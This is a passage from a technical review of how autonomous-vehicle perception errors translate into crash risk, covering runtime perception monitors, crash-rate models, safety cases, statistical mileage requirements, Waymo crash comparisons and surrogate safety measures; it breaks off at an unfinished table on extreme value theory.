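
The comparison in step 4 starts by setting a danger level that most futures in the perceived scene, say 95%, stay below. The relative risk is the probability that the alternative scene exceeds this level when the perceived scene does not. The monitor doesn't know how the dangers in the two scenes are linked, so it calculates the lowest value that the relative risk could have:

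lowest relative risk = 1 − (share of alternative futures below the level ÷ share of perceived futures below it)

If only 5% of the alternative futures stay below the level, the result is 1 − 0.05 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.95. An allowance for the limited number of samples lowers it to 0.91, just above the alarm threshold of 0.9. Because the method compares two scenes, dangers that perception has handled correctly do not set off the alarm. If a car cuts in sharply and perception tracks it well, an error about a distant cyclist at the same moment has little effect.

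Antonante and colleagues built 100 scenarios from nuPlan, a large collection of recorded drives, and injected faults such as flickering pedestrians, phantom obstacles and wrong speeds. The simulated vehicle crashed in 24 of them. The counts below are calculated from the published rates, with each method at its best setting.

| Method | Crashes flagged (of 24) | Needless alarms (of 76) | Average warning before a crash |
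|---|---|---|---|
| Task-aware monitor | 22 | 5 | 4.7 s |
| Collision probability | 22 | 57 | 4.3 s |
| Worst-case reachability | 23 | 71 | 7.1 s |

The task-aware monitor had an F1 score, which combines the share of crashes flagged with the share of alarms that were justified, of 0.86, against 0.43 for collision probability and 0.39 for worst-case reachability. The worst-case method assumes that other road users may try to collide, so it raised the alarm in nearly every scenario. It caught one more crash than the task-aware monitor but raised 66 more needless alarms. Half of the task-aware monitor's warnings came less than about three seconds before impact. At 20 m/s, a warning three seconds before impact leaves 60 m, enough for a car to stop for a stationary obstacle by braking at about 3.3 m/s².

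The comparison favours the monitor in some respects. Antonante and colleagues made the alternative scene by adding slight noise to the true one (0.2 m in position and 0.1 m/s in speed), so the monitor had nearly perfect information about perception errors. The collision-probability method used the same scenes, but the worst-case method did not. The monitor's best score, 0.86, is also an experimental result that the theorem does not support, because it came from setting the danger level at 99% of perceived futures. With 1,000 samples, the sampling allowance is too large to locate that level, and the published formula then gives a lowest relative risk of zero. About 15,000 samples would be enough.

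The method's biggest gap is that it assumes another program has already detected the failure. If the camera and radar both miss a pedestrian, their outputs match, so the alternative scene is the same as the perceived one and the relative risk is close to zero. A detector that caught 70% of dangerous failures would reduce the share of crashes flagged from 92% to about 64%. False detections would also cause needless alarms. Antonante and colleagues left testing a complete system to future work.

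The vehicle must also respond suitably to an alarm. In *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) simulated a car that swerves at a T-junction once the calculated risk passes a threshold. Over 1,880 runs with different speeds, times to collision and levels of grip, steering strategies avoided 81% of collisions, and they reduced the average impact speed to 9.0 km/h, compared with 18.9 km/h for emergency braking alone. But the simulation assumes that perception has correctly identified the hazard. A hard swerve around a falsely detected hazard could cause a crash, so swerving calls for stronger evidence than gentle braking.

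### Taking a better look

When its risk estimate is uncertain, a vehicle could use more computing power on the same image instead of braking. Pham Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, tested whether this leads to better decisions. They ran the same camera-based detector at low and high resolution on recorded drives, passed the resulting object lists to the same controller, and scored its commands against the true scene. The score penalised both insufficient and unnecessary braking.

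The sharper image usually didn't change the braking score. In one set of 3,376 frames, it changed the score in 273. Across the datasets and controllers, between 34% and 62% of the changes were for the worse. In one frame, the software detected a bus only in the sharper image. The bus was outside the vehicle's path, but the software estimated its position from a single camera and placed it inside the path, so the controller braked hard unnecessarily. With the low-resolution image, the controller correctly kept driving.

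Pham Cong and Luong found that using high resolution for every frame did not reliably improve braking across all 850 scenes of the nuScenes dataset. A perfect selector that used it for at most one frame in five would have removed 31% of the braking penalty, but it would have to know the outcome beforehand. Trained selectors recovered part of that gain, but lost most of their advantage once the computation needed to run them was counted. Each decision was scored separately, so a needless brake command counts in full even if the next frame would have cancelled it. The results still show that a vehicle can't assume a more accurate object list will make its next action safer.

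### Worst case or probability?

In one example, both cars travel at a measured 20 m/s, and the measurement error in the lead car's speed is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 m/s.

| Method | Required gap | The guarantee fails if |
|---|---|---|
| RSS with the measured speed | 40.4 m | The lead car is slower than measured |
| Mean of the worst 5% of errors (CVaR) | 45.3 m | The error distribution is wrong |
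| 1% limit on the chance of too short a gap | 45.9 m | The error distribution is wrong |
| Conformal margin from 99 recorded errors, 1% failure rate | About 46 m | Conditions differ from the recordings |
| Lead car treated as stationary | 65.4 m | The ego vehicle brakes less well than assumed |

In all but the last row, the lead car is also assumed to brake at no more than 8 m/s². The three probabilistic methods give almost the same gap, so the choice between them matters little when the errors are well-behaved. The gaps differ more when the errors have a long tail or the weather changes.

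Supporters of worst-case methods can argue that nobody knows the probabilities that matter. Crashes come from the tail of the error distribution, and a curve fitted to ordinary driving has a tail whose shape is largely assumed. A worst-case envelope depends on a few stated limits that a regulator can read, such as maximum braking of 8 m/s² for the lead car, and investigators can check after a crash whether the car braked harder than that. More uncertainty also always enlarges the set of motions the vehicle must allow for and makes it more careful, so dilution, where added uncertainty lowers the estimated risk, cannot occur.

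Worst-case methods also rely on probabilities, but only implicitly. Assuming braking of at most 8 m/s² rather than 10 means judging that harder braking is rare enough to ignore, and Theunisse had to choose a confidence level for every sensor error. Too much caution can also make driving less safe, because needless braking can cause rear-end crashes and developers may weaken a safeguard that activates too often, as Uber did with emergency braking before the Tempe crash.

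Worst-case limits and probabilities suit different quantities. Tyres limit how hard a car can brake, and a pedestrian can run only so far in a second, so over a short horizon a vehicle can allow for the worst-case movement without giving up much road, and it needs no statistics to do so. Perception errors have no such physical limit, because a sensor can miss a lorry completely, and a vehicle that allowed for that everywhere could not move. A stated probability is the more honest choice for these errors, provided that developers measure it separately for fog, rain and darkness and widen the safety margin where they have little data.

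## What accident rate follows from a given rate of perception errors?

Most perception errors do no harm, so even a carefully measured error rate for fog, rain or darkness is not enough to predict how often a vehicle will crash. Engineers also need a model of which errors end in a collision. With that model, they can predict a crash rate from test results or work out how reliable perception has to be to achieve an acceptable crash rate.

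### Multiplying errors by situations

Oboril and colleagues, of Intel and Mobileye, published one of the simplest models in 2022. An error causes a crash only if it happens in a situation where it matters, so

crash rate = rate of dangerous errors × probability of being in a situation where they matter

The full model calculates this separately for errors that understate the danger, such as missed detections, and errors that overstate it, such as false alarms. It also divides driving into speed ranges and adds up the results, weighted by the share of driving time in each range.

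They worked through one case, in which cars follow each other on German motorways and only severe crashes count. They left out false alarms because these rarely cause severe crashes there. If a phantom object makes a car brake hard for one second at 130 km/h, a severe crash follows only if the next car is less than 20 m behind. A missed detection counts as dangerous if it reverses the planner's safety check and can cause a severe crash. The check is reversed when the true gap is shorter than the safe distance under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) but the planner's estimate of the gap is longer. They defined a severe crash as one with a speed difference of more than 30 km/h at impact.

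To find out how often such a miss would matter, they used HighD, which contains 150 hours of drone recordings of motorway traffic. They counted a situation as dangerous if the car ahead was slowing down, or if the time to collision (TTC) was below 5 seconds on the cautious assumption that the following car might accelerate at 2 m/s².

| | 80–100 km/h | 100–130 km/h | 130–180 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
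| Share of driving time | 0.234 | 0.640 | 0.126 |
| Car ahead slowing down | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.023 |
| Close to a car that is accelerating | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Close to a car at constant speed | 0.279 | 0.152 | 0.088 |
| Any dangerous situation | 0.308 | 0.176 | 0.115 |
| Share of time × any dangerous situation | 0.072 | 0.113 | 0.014 |

The bottom row adds up to 0.199, so a dangerous miss has about a one in five chance of coinciding with a situation where it matters. The paper's text gives this factor as 0.176, the value for the middle speed range alone, but its results use 0.199. According to the table in Oboril and colleagues' paper, the middle range contributes 57% of the total crash rate, because cars spend most of their time in it. They suggest that the slowest range contributes most, but it is only the most dangerous per hour.

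### The error rate that a crash target allows

Dividing the target by this factor gives the permitted rate of dangerous misses:

permitted miss rate = target crash rate ÷ 0.199

To keep severe crashes to one per million hours of driving, a perception system can make up to 5 dangerous misses per million hours. That is about one every 200,000 hours, or 23 years of continuous driving.

Matching human drivers would be easier. In 2019, German motorways had 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries over 252.8 billion kilometres. At an average of 100 km/h, that is one per 127,000 hours. A system could match this rate with one dangerous miss in about 25,000 hours, or roughly three years of continuous driving. The safety standard ISO 21448 also starts from crash statistics. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) applies the standard's method to automatic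 brakes that activate needlessly. Its benchmark is the average distance that human drivers cover between rear-end collisions.

The situation factor therefore loosens the requirement on perception only fivefold, and its value depends on what counts as dangerous. With the 45% figure from the opening section, the permitted rate falls from 5 to 2.2 misses per million hours. The factor also depends on who is driving, because an automated vehicle that kept longer gaps than the human drivers in HighD would spend less time in dangerous situations. Even for human drivers there are too few recordings, since the distribution of speeds still changed considerably with each file that Oboril and colleagues added.

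### A crash every 25 minutes

Oboril and colleagues also ran the calculation forwards. They tested PointPillars, an academic lidar detector, on 1.4 hours of recordings from a public dataset released by the company Lyft. The detector made three dangerous misses, which lasted 17 frames in total:

17 missed frames ÷ 1.4 hours = 12.1 per hour

12.1 per hour × 0.199 = 2.4 severe crashes per hour

That is one crash about every 0.4 hours, or 25 minutes. (The paper labels the 12.1 as errors per second, but the figure is per hour.)

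No deployed vehicle drives like this, and Oboril and colleagues present the figure only as an illustration. The detector found about 90% of objects and worked alone, whereas a real vehicle would combine several cameras, lidars and radars. It also had no tracker to estimate a car's position when detection briefly failed. The calculation also uses inconsistent assumptions. To judge which misses were dangerous, Oboril and colleagues assumed that every undetected car was standing still and that the ego vehicle was driving at the speed limit, but they then multiplied by the probability of being close behind a moving car on a motorway. Elsewhere in the paper, they warn that a worst-case assumption of this kind should apply to both factors.

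The calculation also treats every frame as a new situation, so a miss that lasts ten frames counts as ten chances to crash. Counting the three misses instead of the 17 frames gives one crash every 2.3 hours. With only three events, the true rate could plausibly lie between one crash every 0.8 hours and one every 11 hours.

Neither count reflects how much more dangerous one long gap is than several short ones, and Oboril and colleagues left duration to future work.

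The model also assumes that errors and dangerous situations are independent, which fails whenever something like fog makes both more likely. Suppose spray from the car ahead makes misses five times as frequent in dangerous situations as in the rest of driving. The share of misses that coincide with danger then rises from 0.199 to 0.55, and the predicted crash rate is 2.8 times as high for the same average miss rate. The model can also overestimate the crash rate, because a car close ahead is usually easier to detect than one far away.

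### Eight driving states

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single situation factor with random transitions between eight driving states. Each state specifies whether the ego vehicle is at an intersection or between intersections, whether it is driving above or below 15 m/s (54 km/h), and whether it is braking. Braking at 2 m/s² or more represents the presence of a hazard, and in the model the vehicle can crash only in a braking state.

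A crash in a fast state counts as serious and one in a slow state as minor. This division is rough because severity does not depend on speed alone. *Assessing Effects of Object Detection Performance on Simulated Crash Outcomes* (Galloway, 2023) measured the errors of a test vehicle's perception system on a closed road and fed them into simulated crashes at intersections. The errors changed the estimated risk of injury, mainly by changing the direction of the force on the vehicle.

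The rates at which vehicles move between the eight states come from a private dataset of human driving on multi-lane roads. When the ego vehicle enters a braking state, perception either detects the hazard at once or overlooks it. An overlooked hazard may pass by itself or lead to a crash, or perception may detect it late, when braking may no longer be enough. Planning can also respond wrongly to a hazard that perception detected in time. Planning here includes the safety monitors, separate checks meant to stop a dangerous manoeuvre.

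A crash ends the journey, so the calculation gives a survival function, which is the probability that the car has not crashed by a given time. Popov and colleagues computed the probability of a crash within periods of up to 9,100 hours, slightly more than a year of non-stop driving. In each row of the table below, only the named part of the system can start the sequence that leads to a crash.

| What fails | Assumed failure level | Serious crash within 9,100 hours | Minor crash within 9,100 hours |
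|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Overlooks 1 hazard in 10,000 | About 0.01% | About 0.01% |
| Perception | Overlooks 1 hazard in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Planning | Failure rate of 10⁻⁶ | About 0.1% | About 0.2% |
| Planning | Failure rate of 10⁻⁵ | 1.2% | Slightly over 2% |

The planning figures for 10⁻⁶ are a tenth of those for 10⁻⁵, in line with the proportional relationship that Popov and colleagues report.

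The combined 3% in the last row is quite good by the benchmark in their introduction, although they describe it as poor safety. That benchmark is one accident per 100,000 hours for an average human driver, which implies an 8.7% chance of an accident in 9,100 hours. The comparison is weak evidence about real vehicles, because the failure rates are assumptions and the model leaves out crashes that even perfect automation could not avoid.

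The model can also show where better perception would help most. Overlooked hazards caused more crashes between intersections than at them in fast driving, and more at intersections in slow driving. Popov and colleagues therefore recommend first improving perception for fast driving between intersections.

That ranking depends on how often the modelled vehicle meets hazards in each state, and the transition rates look doubtful. The dataset contains 3,111 cases in which a vehicle left the state of driving fast through an intersection with the brakes off. Only two of those vehicles left it by starting to brake while still fast and at the intersection. Yet this transition has the highest rate of the seven out of that state, 1,800 per hour, apparently because those two vehicles happened to wait only two seconds on average. If the published rates compete with one another, as in an ordinary model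 of this type, the rare transition accounts for a quarter of all departures instead of one in 1,500, and the vehicle leaves the state after half a second on average, compared with almost four seconds in the data. According to an appendix, the model initially leaves out how often each transition occurred.

### Does planning matter more than perception?

Popov and colleagues conclude that planning failures have the dominant effect on safety. They say the worst planning case and the worst perception case differ by two orders of magnitude, but their figures for the two cases differ by a factor of 12 for serious crashes and about 17 for minor ones. In an April keynote, *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Popov (2026) again named unreliable safety monitors as the most damaging weakness.

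The comparison between perception and planning errors uses mismatched units. The perception input is a probability per hazard, such as 1 in 1,000, while the planning input is a rate, which appears from the results to be per hour. A failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, applied continuously, would give a 9% chance of a crash in 9,100 hours. The published total of about 3% would fit a vehicle that faces hazards a third of the time. There is no natural way to compare missing one hazard in 1,000 with one planning failure per 100,000 hours, so the two results do not show whether perception or planning deserves more work.

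*Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier version of the model, which avoids this problem by stating both inputs per hazard. It uses motorway data in which hazards last about four seconds and come about 18 seconds apart, or roughly 1.5 million hazards in 9,100 hours. The probability of a crash is almost 2% if perception overlooks one hazard in 10,000, and over 80% if safety monitors fail at one in a million correctly detected hazards.

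Planning seems to win easily here, but the result follows from a third number. The 2022 model assumes that an overlooked hazard leads to a crash only about once in 9,000 cases:

crashes per hazard through perception = 1/10,000 × 1/9,000 = about 1 in 90 million

crashes per hazard through monitors = 1 in a million

If one overlooked hazard in 100 led to a crash, the two contributions would be equal. Popov and colleagues had no data for the probability that an overlooked hazard leads to a crash, and varied it only within a narrow range. Oboril and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2022 model, in effect set it to 1, because they count every dangerous miss that coincides with a dangerous situation as a crash. The true value must lie between these extremes. Many situations with a TTC below 5 seconds end without a crash even if the vehicle does not react, but one crash in 9,000 seems low.

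The main perception study in the 2025 paper goes further by assuming that perception always detects a hazard eventually and that a crash can happen only after detection. In a similar study in the 2026 talk, Popov set the probability of a crash after late detection at one in a million. Under assumptions like these, perception failures can hardly cause crashes.

Another study in the 2025 paper does allow crashes while a hazard is overlooked, and its results suggest the opposite. In this study, perception overlooks one hazard in 10,000. The probability of a serious crash within 9,100 hours is 1.8% with a planning failure rate of 10⁻⁵ and 0.6% with a rate of 10⁻⁶. Making planning ten times as reliable therefore reduces this probability only to a third. If the part due to planning is proportional to the planning failure rate, about 0.5 percentage points remain however reliable planning is, and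 this remainder must come from overlooked hazards. At the lower planning failure rate, overlooked hazards then account for more than three quarters of serious crashes. Minor crashes show the same pattern.

The doubtful transition rates may exaggerate this share. A vehicle that changes state too often meets too many separate hazards, which inflates crashes from overlooked hazards more than crashes from planning. Popov and colleagues are right that a planner has to handle every hazard that perception detects, so even a tiny failure probability per hazard adds up. Their results support a strict requirement for planning, but they do not show that planning matters more than perception.

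### Why duration seems not to matter

In the 2022 model, Popov and colleagues varied the average time that perception overlooks a hazard from 0.8 to 3.2 seconds, and the probability of a crash hardly changed. Delays ten times as long made no visible difference either. The researchers concluded that developers do not need to estimate this time precisely, and the finding appears again in the 2026 talk.

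The Popov model gives each overlooked hazard a fixed probability of leading to a crash, whether perception overlooks it for half a second or half a minute. In the simulated drives described earlier, which accounted for braking distances, the length of detection gaps affected collisions much more than the detection rate did. A developer who relied on the Popov model would therefore stop measuring gap length, one of the most important properties of a perception system. Letting the probability of a crash rise with the time the vehicle loses would correct this.

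The model also leaves out some kinds of dependence. It lets planning fail more often after a late detection, by a factor of up to 1,000 in one set of experiments, but it gives every hazard of a given kind the same chance of being overlooked. It therefore cannot represent a night of heavy rain in which perception overlooks more hazards and each is harder to survive. Popov and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that overlooked hazards may belong to a different category from the rest, but did not explore the possibility.

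### From missed frames to dangerous sequences

A single missed frame is not normally enough to cause a crash, so a useful requirement has to describe a sequence of missed frames. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) shows how to include such sequences in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Existing safety cases included claims about the whole vehicle, such as its crash rate, and about the detector, such as the share of images in which it finds a traffic light, but no calculation to connect them.

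Their method lists the scenarios in which perception errors can cause a crash, and for each one multiplies three upper limits:

crash limit = how often the scenario occurs × chance of a dangerous error sequence in it × chance that the sequence causes a crash

The limits for all scenarios are then added up, plus an allowance for scenarios nobody has thought of. As a starting point for that allowance, Salay and colleagues mention a US list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported crashes involving light vehicles, leaving 0.6% uncovered.

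Their worked example is a car approaching a stopped car at 40 km/h, again with PointPillars as the detector. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The car starts to brake gently about 35 m away and needs 5.5 seconds to stop. At ten frames per second, that is 55 frames.
2. Physics and simulation give the shortest interruption of braking that can cause a crash. It lasts 0.48 seconds, starts 19.65 m from the stopped car and assumes that the ego vehicle accelerates in the meantime. That is five frames.
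3. The tracker drops an object only after nine consecutive missed frames, so a crash requires at least 9 + 5 = 14 missed frames.
4. The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of ordinary frames and 4.5% of frames from crowded scenes. Allowing for sampling error raises these figures to 6.7% and 11.0%.
5. If misses are independent, the binomial formula gives the probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames. It is about 1 in 87,000 for ordinary scenes and 1 in 490 for crowded ones.
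6. Weighted by how common each kind of scene is, the limit is about 1 failed stop in 10,000.

Crowded scenes contribute 89% of this limit, although they make up at most 4.3% of driving and the detector performed slightly better in them. Their allowance for sampling error is much larger because the test set contained only 67 crowded frames, compared with 1,479 ordinary ones. If the test set had as many crowded frames as ordinary ones, and the miss rate stayed the same, the overall limit would be almost nine times lower. Collecting more crowded scenes would therefore lower the limit more than slightly improving the detector would.

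Salay and colleagues assume one such stop every 500 m and arrive at a final limit of 2.2 in 10 million on the probability of a crash per frame. An hour contains 36,000 frames, so the limit is about 0.008 crashes per hour, or one in 125 hours. It is cautious in one respect, because it counts every approach with 14 or more misses as a crash, even if the misses are scattered and the tracker never loses the car.

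The calculation assumes that misses in different frames are independent, which is not a cautious assumption. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that if a detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably miss that car in every frame. Suppose one stopped car in 1,000 is of this kind. The average miss rate per frame rises by only 0.1 percentage points, which would barely show up in a test. But the probability of a failed stop rises from 1 in 10,000 to 11 in 10,000, and the limit becomes one crash in about 11 hours.

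How good the detector must be also depends on whether its misses are independent. At 40 km/h the vehicle makes 80 such stops an hour, so a target of one crash per million hours allows one failed stop in 80 million. If misses are independent, a detector that misses 3.8% of frames meets the target. If some cars stay undetected throughout, they can make up at most one in 80 million stopped cars, however well the detector performs on the others. If a requirement specified only a miss rate per frame, a detector could meet it and still cause far more crashes than the target allows.

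Salay and colleagues want separate formulas for typical and unusual cars. Such changes are manageable because each claim in their argument depends on the claims below it through an explicit formula. When developers retrain the detector, they have to measure its miss rates again, but they can keep the scenarios, the physics and the rest of the argument.

Measuring performance over whole sequences takes far more data than measuring it over single frames. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) examined whether lidar detection settings that met a performance target in one condition would also meet it in another. The study could answer this in most cases when it counted single frames, but in almost none when it counted whole sequences. The frame results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the study's error limits hold only if the counted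 units are independent, and neighbouring frames usually show the same car in the same light.

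## How can risk estimates be tested when serious crashes are rare?

Comparing a risk estimate with real crashes takes even more data than testing perception over whole driving sequences. A fleet can drive for years without a fatal crash, which leaves almost nothing to compare the estimate with. Engineers can wait for the fleet to drive more miles, or they can use substitutes for crashes, such as near misses and simulations, but then they have to test the substitutes too.

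### Calibration

A risk estimate is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. When a vehicle estimates a 1% risk of a crash in the next few seconds, a crash should follow within that time in about 1% of such cases. To check this, engineers group recorded moments by estimated risk and compare each group's estimate with how often the event followed.

Doubling every estimate would leave the ranking of manoeuvres unchanged, but estimates that had been calibrated would now be twice too high. If every moment were instead assigned the fleet's average risk, the estimates would be perfectly calibrated, but a planner couldn't use them to choose between manoeuvres.

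Engineers can test risk estimates for common events with relatively little data. Suppose 10,000 separate moments each have an estimated 1% risk of hard braking. If the estimate is calibrated, about 100 of them will end in hard braking. That count typically varies by about 10 by chance, so an error of a factor of two is easy to detect. If the estimated risk is instead one in a million, 10,000 moments produce 0.01 events on average, and engineers need 100 million moments to expect 100 events. The moments must also be separate, because ten frames of one near miss count as one observation.

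Like the coverage of conformal margins, a risk estimate can be accurate on average but far off in rare conditions. Suppose the true risk is 0.6% in clear weather and 8.6% in fog, and fog makes up 5% of the moments. An estimate of 1% in all conditions matches the average but understates the risk in fog by a factor of nearly nine.

The vehicle's own reactions also complicate comparing risk estimates with crash records. If the vehicle estimates a 1% risk and then brakes, fewer than 1% of such moments will end in a crash, even if the estimate was right about what would have happened without braking. Developers therefore have to state whether an estimate assumes that the vehicle keeps to its plan or that it responds to danger. They can use recorded drives to directly check only estimates that account for the response.

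### How many miles are enough?

Even a record with no crashes sets a limit on the crash rate. If events happen independently at a constant rate per mile, then

chance of no events in n miles = (1 − rate)ⁿ ≈ exp(−rate × n)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which an empty record would have only a 5% chance. Setting exp(−rate × n) to 0.05 gives rate × n = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

95% upper bound on the rate = 3 ÷ n

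*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research institute RAND, applies this reasoning to deaths. In 2013, the US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that automated vehicles have a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles (440 million km), without a death. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years.

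If one death occurs, the upper bound rises from about 3 ÷ n to about 4.7 ÷ n, and the fleet needs 435 million miles instead of 275 million. A good system can easily fail the 275-million-mile test by bad luck. If its true death rate is half the human one, it has only a 22% chance of finishing without a death.

Measuring a rate takes far more driving than setting an upper bound on it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, because the relative error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of deaths. At the death rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred vehicles. Safer vehicles would need even more miles. Injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so the zero-event test for injuries needs only about 4 million miles.

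### What robotaxi records can settle

When RAND published its report, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in automated mode. Its successor, Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. The counts in the last column are calculated from the differences Waymo published.

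| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | Waymo crashes (expected at the human rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | About 183 (1,024) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | About 80 (437) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | About 3 (58) |

Three serious crashes is a small count, but the number expected under the human benchmark is large enough to show a clear reduction. A count of three is plausible if the true average is anywhere between 0.6 and 8.8, so the reduction is at least about 85% if the benchmark is right.

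The human benchmark is harder to estimate than Waymo's own crash rate. Waymo's injury crash rate varies only between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles from city to city, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction therefore differs between cities mostly because the benchmark does. Waymo also adjusts the injury benchmark upwards because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the adjustment does not change the conclusion.

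Independent researchers found a similar pattern in a smaller dataset. For *Rise of the machines*, a study for the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of individual crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers. The comparison covers 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles, according to Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes the advantage as "on a limited scale" and calls for better federal monitoring.

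Insurance claims are another check because they do not depend on police reports. In a June 2026 review of the evidence, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when the comparison was limited to drivers of recent car models, so newer safety equipment explains little of the gap.

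Crash rates by type tell us more about perception than the total crash rate does. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, divided the crashes from Waymo's first 56.7 million miles into 11 types and found that Waymo did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of them. In Waymo's latest data, its rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower than that of human drivers, but its rate of front-to-rear injury crashes was only 48% lower. Front-to-rear crashes now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, and in most of them another driver may have hit the Waymo from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often. These counts include any crashes caused by needless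 braking, so they also capture some of the harm from false alarms.

Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistical conclusion about deaths, which it counts together with serious injuries. Even if nobody had died in its 271.3 million miles, the upper bound on its death rate would be 1.11 per 100 million miles, just above RAND's benchmark of 1.09. That benchmark is also a poor comparison because it covers all US roads and vehicle types, including motorcycles. It is also hard to decide which deaths to count. *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (CBS News, 2026) reports that a man in Dallas died in August 2026 after one car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane. A measure that counts every crash a vehicle is involved in would include his death, although the police account suggests that better perception might not have prevented it.

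Carrier Management notes that mileage data were available only for Waymo, so researchers cannot calculate crash rates for other companies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data and covers every company that reports crashes. This comparison can't show how often any company's vehicles crash. If intersection crashes make up a small share of a fleet's total, the fleet could have few crashes at intersections or many crashes elsewhere.

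Crash records also measure how safely the whole vehicle drives, not how accurate its risk estimates are. A vehicle that overestimates every risk tenfold may have an excellent record because it drives cautiously, while one with accurate estimates may have a poor record because its planner does not use them. Checking the estimates requires events more common than crashes.

### Near misses

Traffic researchers have used near misses as a substitute for crashes since the 1970s. The formulas that grade near misses are called surrogate safety measures, and the best known is time to collision (TTC). A surrogate is useful only if it rates the situations that precede crashes as riskier than ordinary ones, and if the ratio of near misses to crashes stays roughly constant. Researchers have tested the first condition much more often than the second.

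Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Collision Risk from Naturalistic Driving with Generalised Surrogate Safety Measures*, trained a neural network on ordinary driving alone, without any examples of crashes. For each combination of speeds, directions and other conditions, such as weather and road surface, the network estimates how much space road users normally keep. It then scores an encounter by how unusually close it is:

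score = log₁₀(ln 0.5 ÷ ln(share of normal encounters with more space))

The fraction inside the logarithm is the number of normal encounters needed for a 50% chance that at least one is as close as the encounter being scored. If 1 in 100 normal encounters is at least that close, the number is 69 and the score is 1.8. If 1 in 10,000 is, the number is about 6,900 and the score is 3.8. An encounter with the median spacing scores 0.

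The test used 2,591 real crashes and near-crashes reconstructed from a large US study of instrumented cars. Given only the road users' motion at each instant, the method provided a median warning of 2.6 seconds. Its area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises what share of dangerous events a method catches and what share of its alarms are justified, was 0.9 out of 1. The method did better than existing measures in rear-end, merging and crossing conflicts. These results are strong evidence that it ranks situations well by risk, especially since its network had never been trained on a crash.

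Test results are weaker evidence about the number of false alarms on the road, because the share of alarms that are justified depends on how common danger is in the test data. Suppose a method catches 90% of dangerous encounters and gives a false alarm in 1% of safe ones. About 99% of its alarms are justified if half the encounters are dangerous, but fewer than 1% are if only 1 in 10,000 is dangerous.

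The score measures how unusual an encounter is, not how likely it is to end in a crash. If drivers typically follow one another at 20 m both on clear days and in fog, a 20 m gap gets the same score in both, although it is more dangerous in fog. Jiao and colleagues assume only that less space means more risk under the same conditions. Comparing scores across conditions also requires assuming that normal spacing is equally safe in all of them. Turning the scores into calibrated crash probabilities would therefore require crash counts for each condition.

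*PRISMA* (2023) derives measures that give the probability of an event, such as a crash, in the near future from a given starting situation. It can reproduce several known measures. It checks a measure by calculating whether the estimated risk rises or falls when one input changes slightly, and comparing the result with what engineers expect. For example, risk should rise if the closing speed rises or the gap shrinks.

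That check would catch the rate model described earlier whose crash probability fell as the ego vehicle approached a stationary car at higher speeds. It would not catch a measure that overestimates every risk by a factor of ten, since the estimates would still rise and fall as expected. *PRISMA* also covers only vehicles in line with each other and leaves crossing traffic and pedestrians to future work.

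### From near misses to crashes

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, offers a way to estimate a crash rate from near misses. Engineers use it in the same way to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. They choose a threshold, keep only the events beyond it, and fit a curve to how far those events go:

chance of going at least y past the threshold = (1 + shape × y ÷ scale)^(−1 ÷ shape)

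The scale describes how far a typical near miss goes past the threshold, and the shape describes how quickly more extreme events become rare. When the shape is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y ÷ scale).

In an invented example, an encounter counts as a near miss if two cars avoid each other by less than one second. A crash is then a near miss in which that gap falls to zero, a full second past the threshold. If the scale parameter is 0.15 seconds, the predicted number of crashes depends almost entirely on the shape parameter.

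| Shape | Near misses under half a second, per 100 | Crashes per 10,000 near misses |
|---|---|---|
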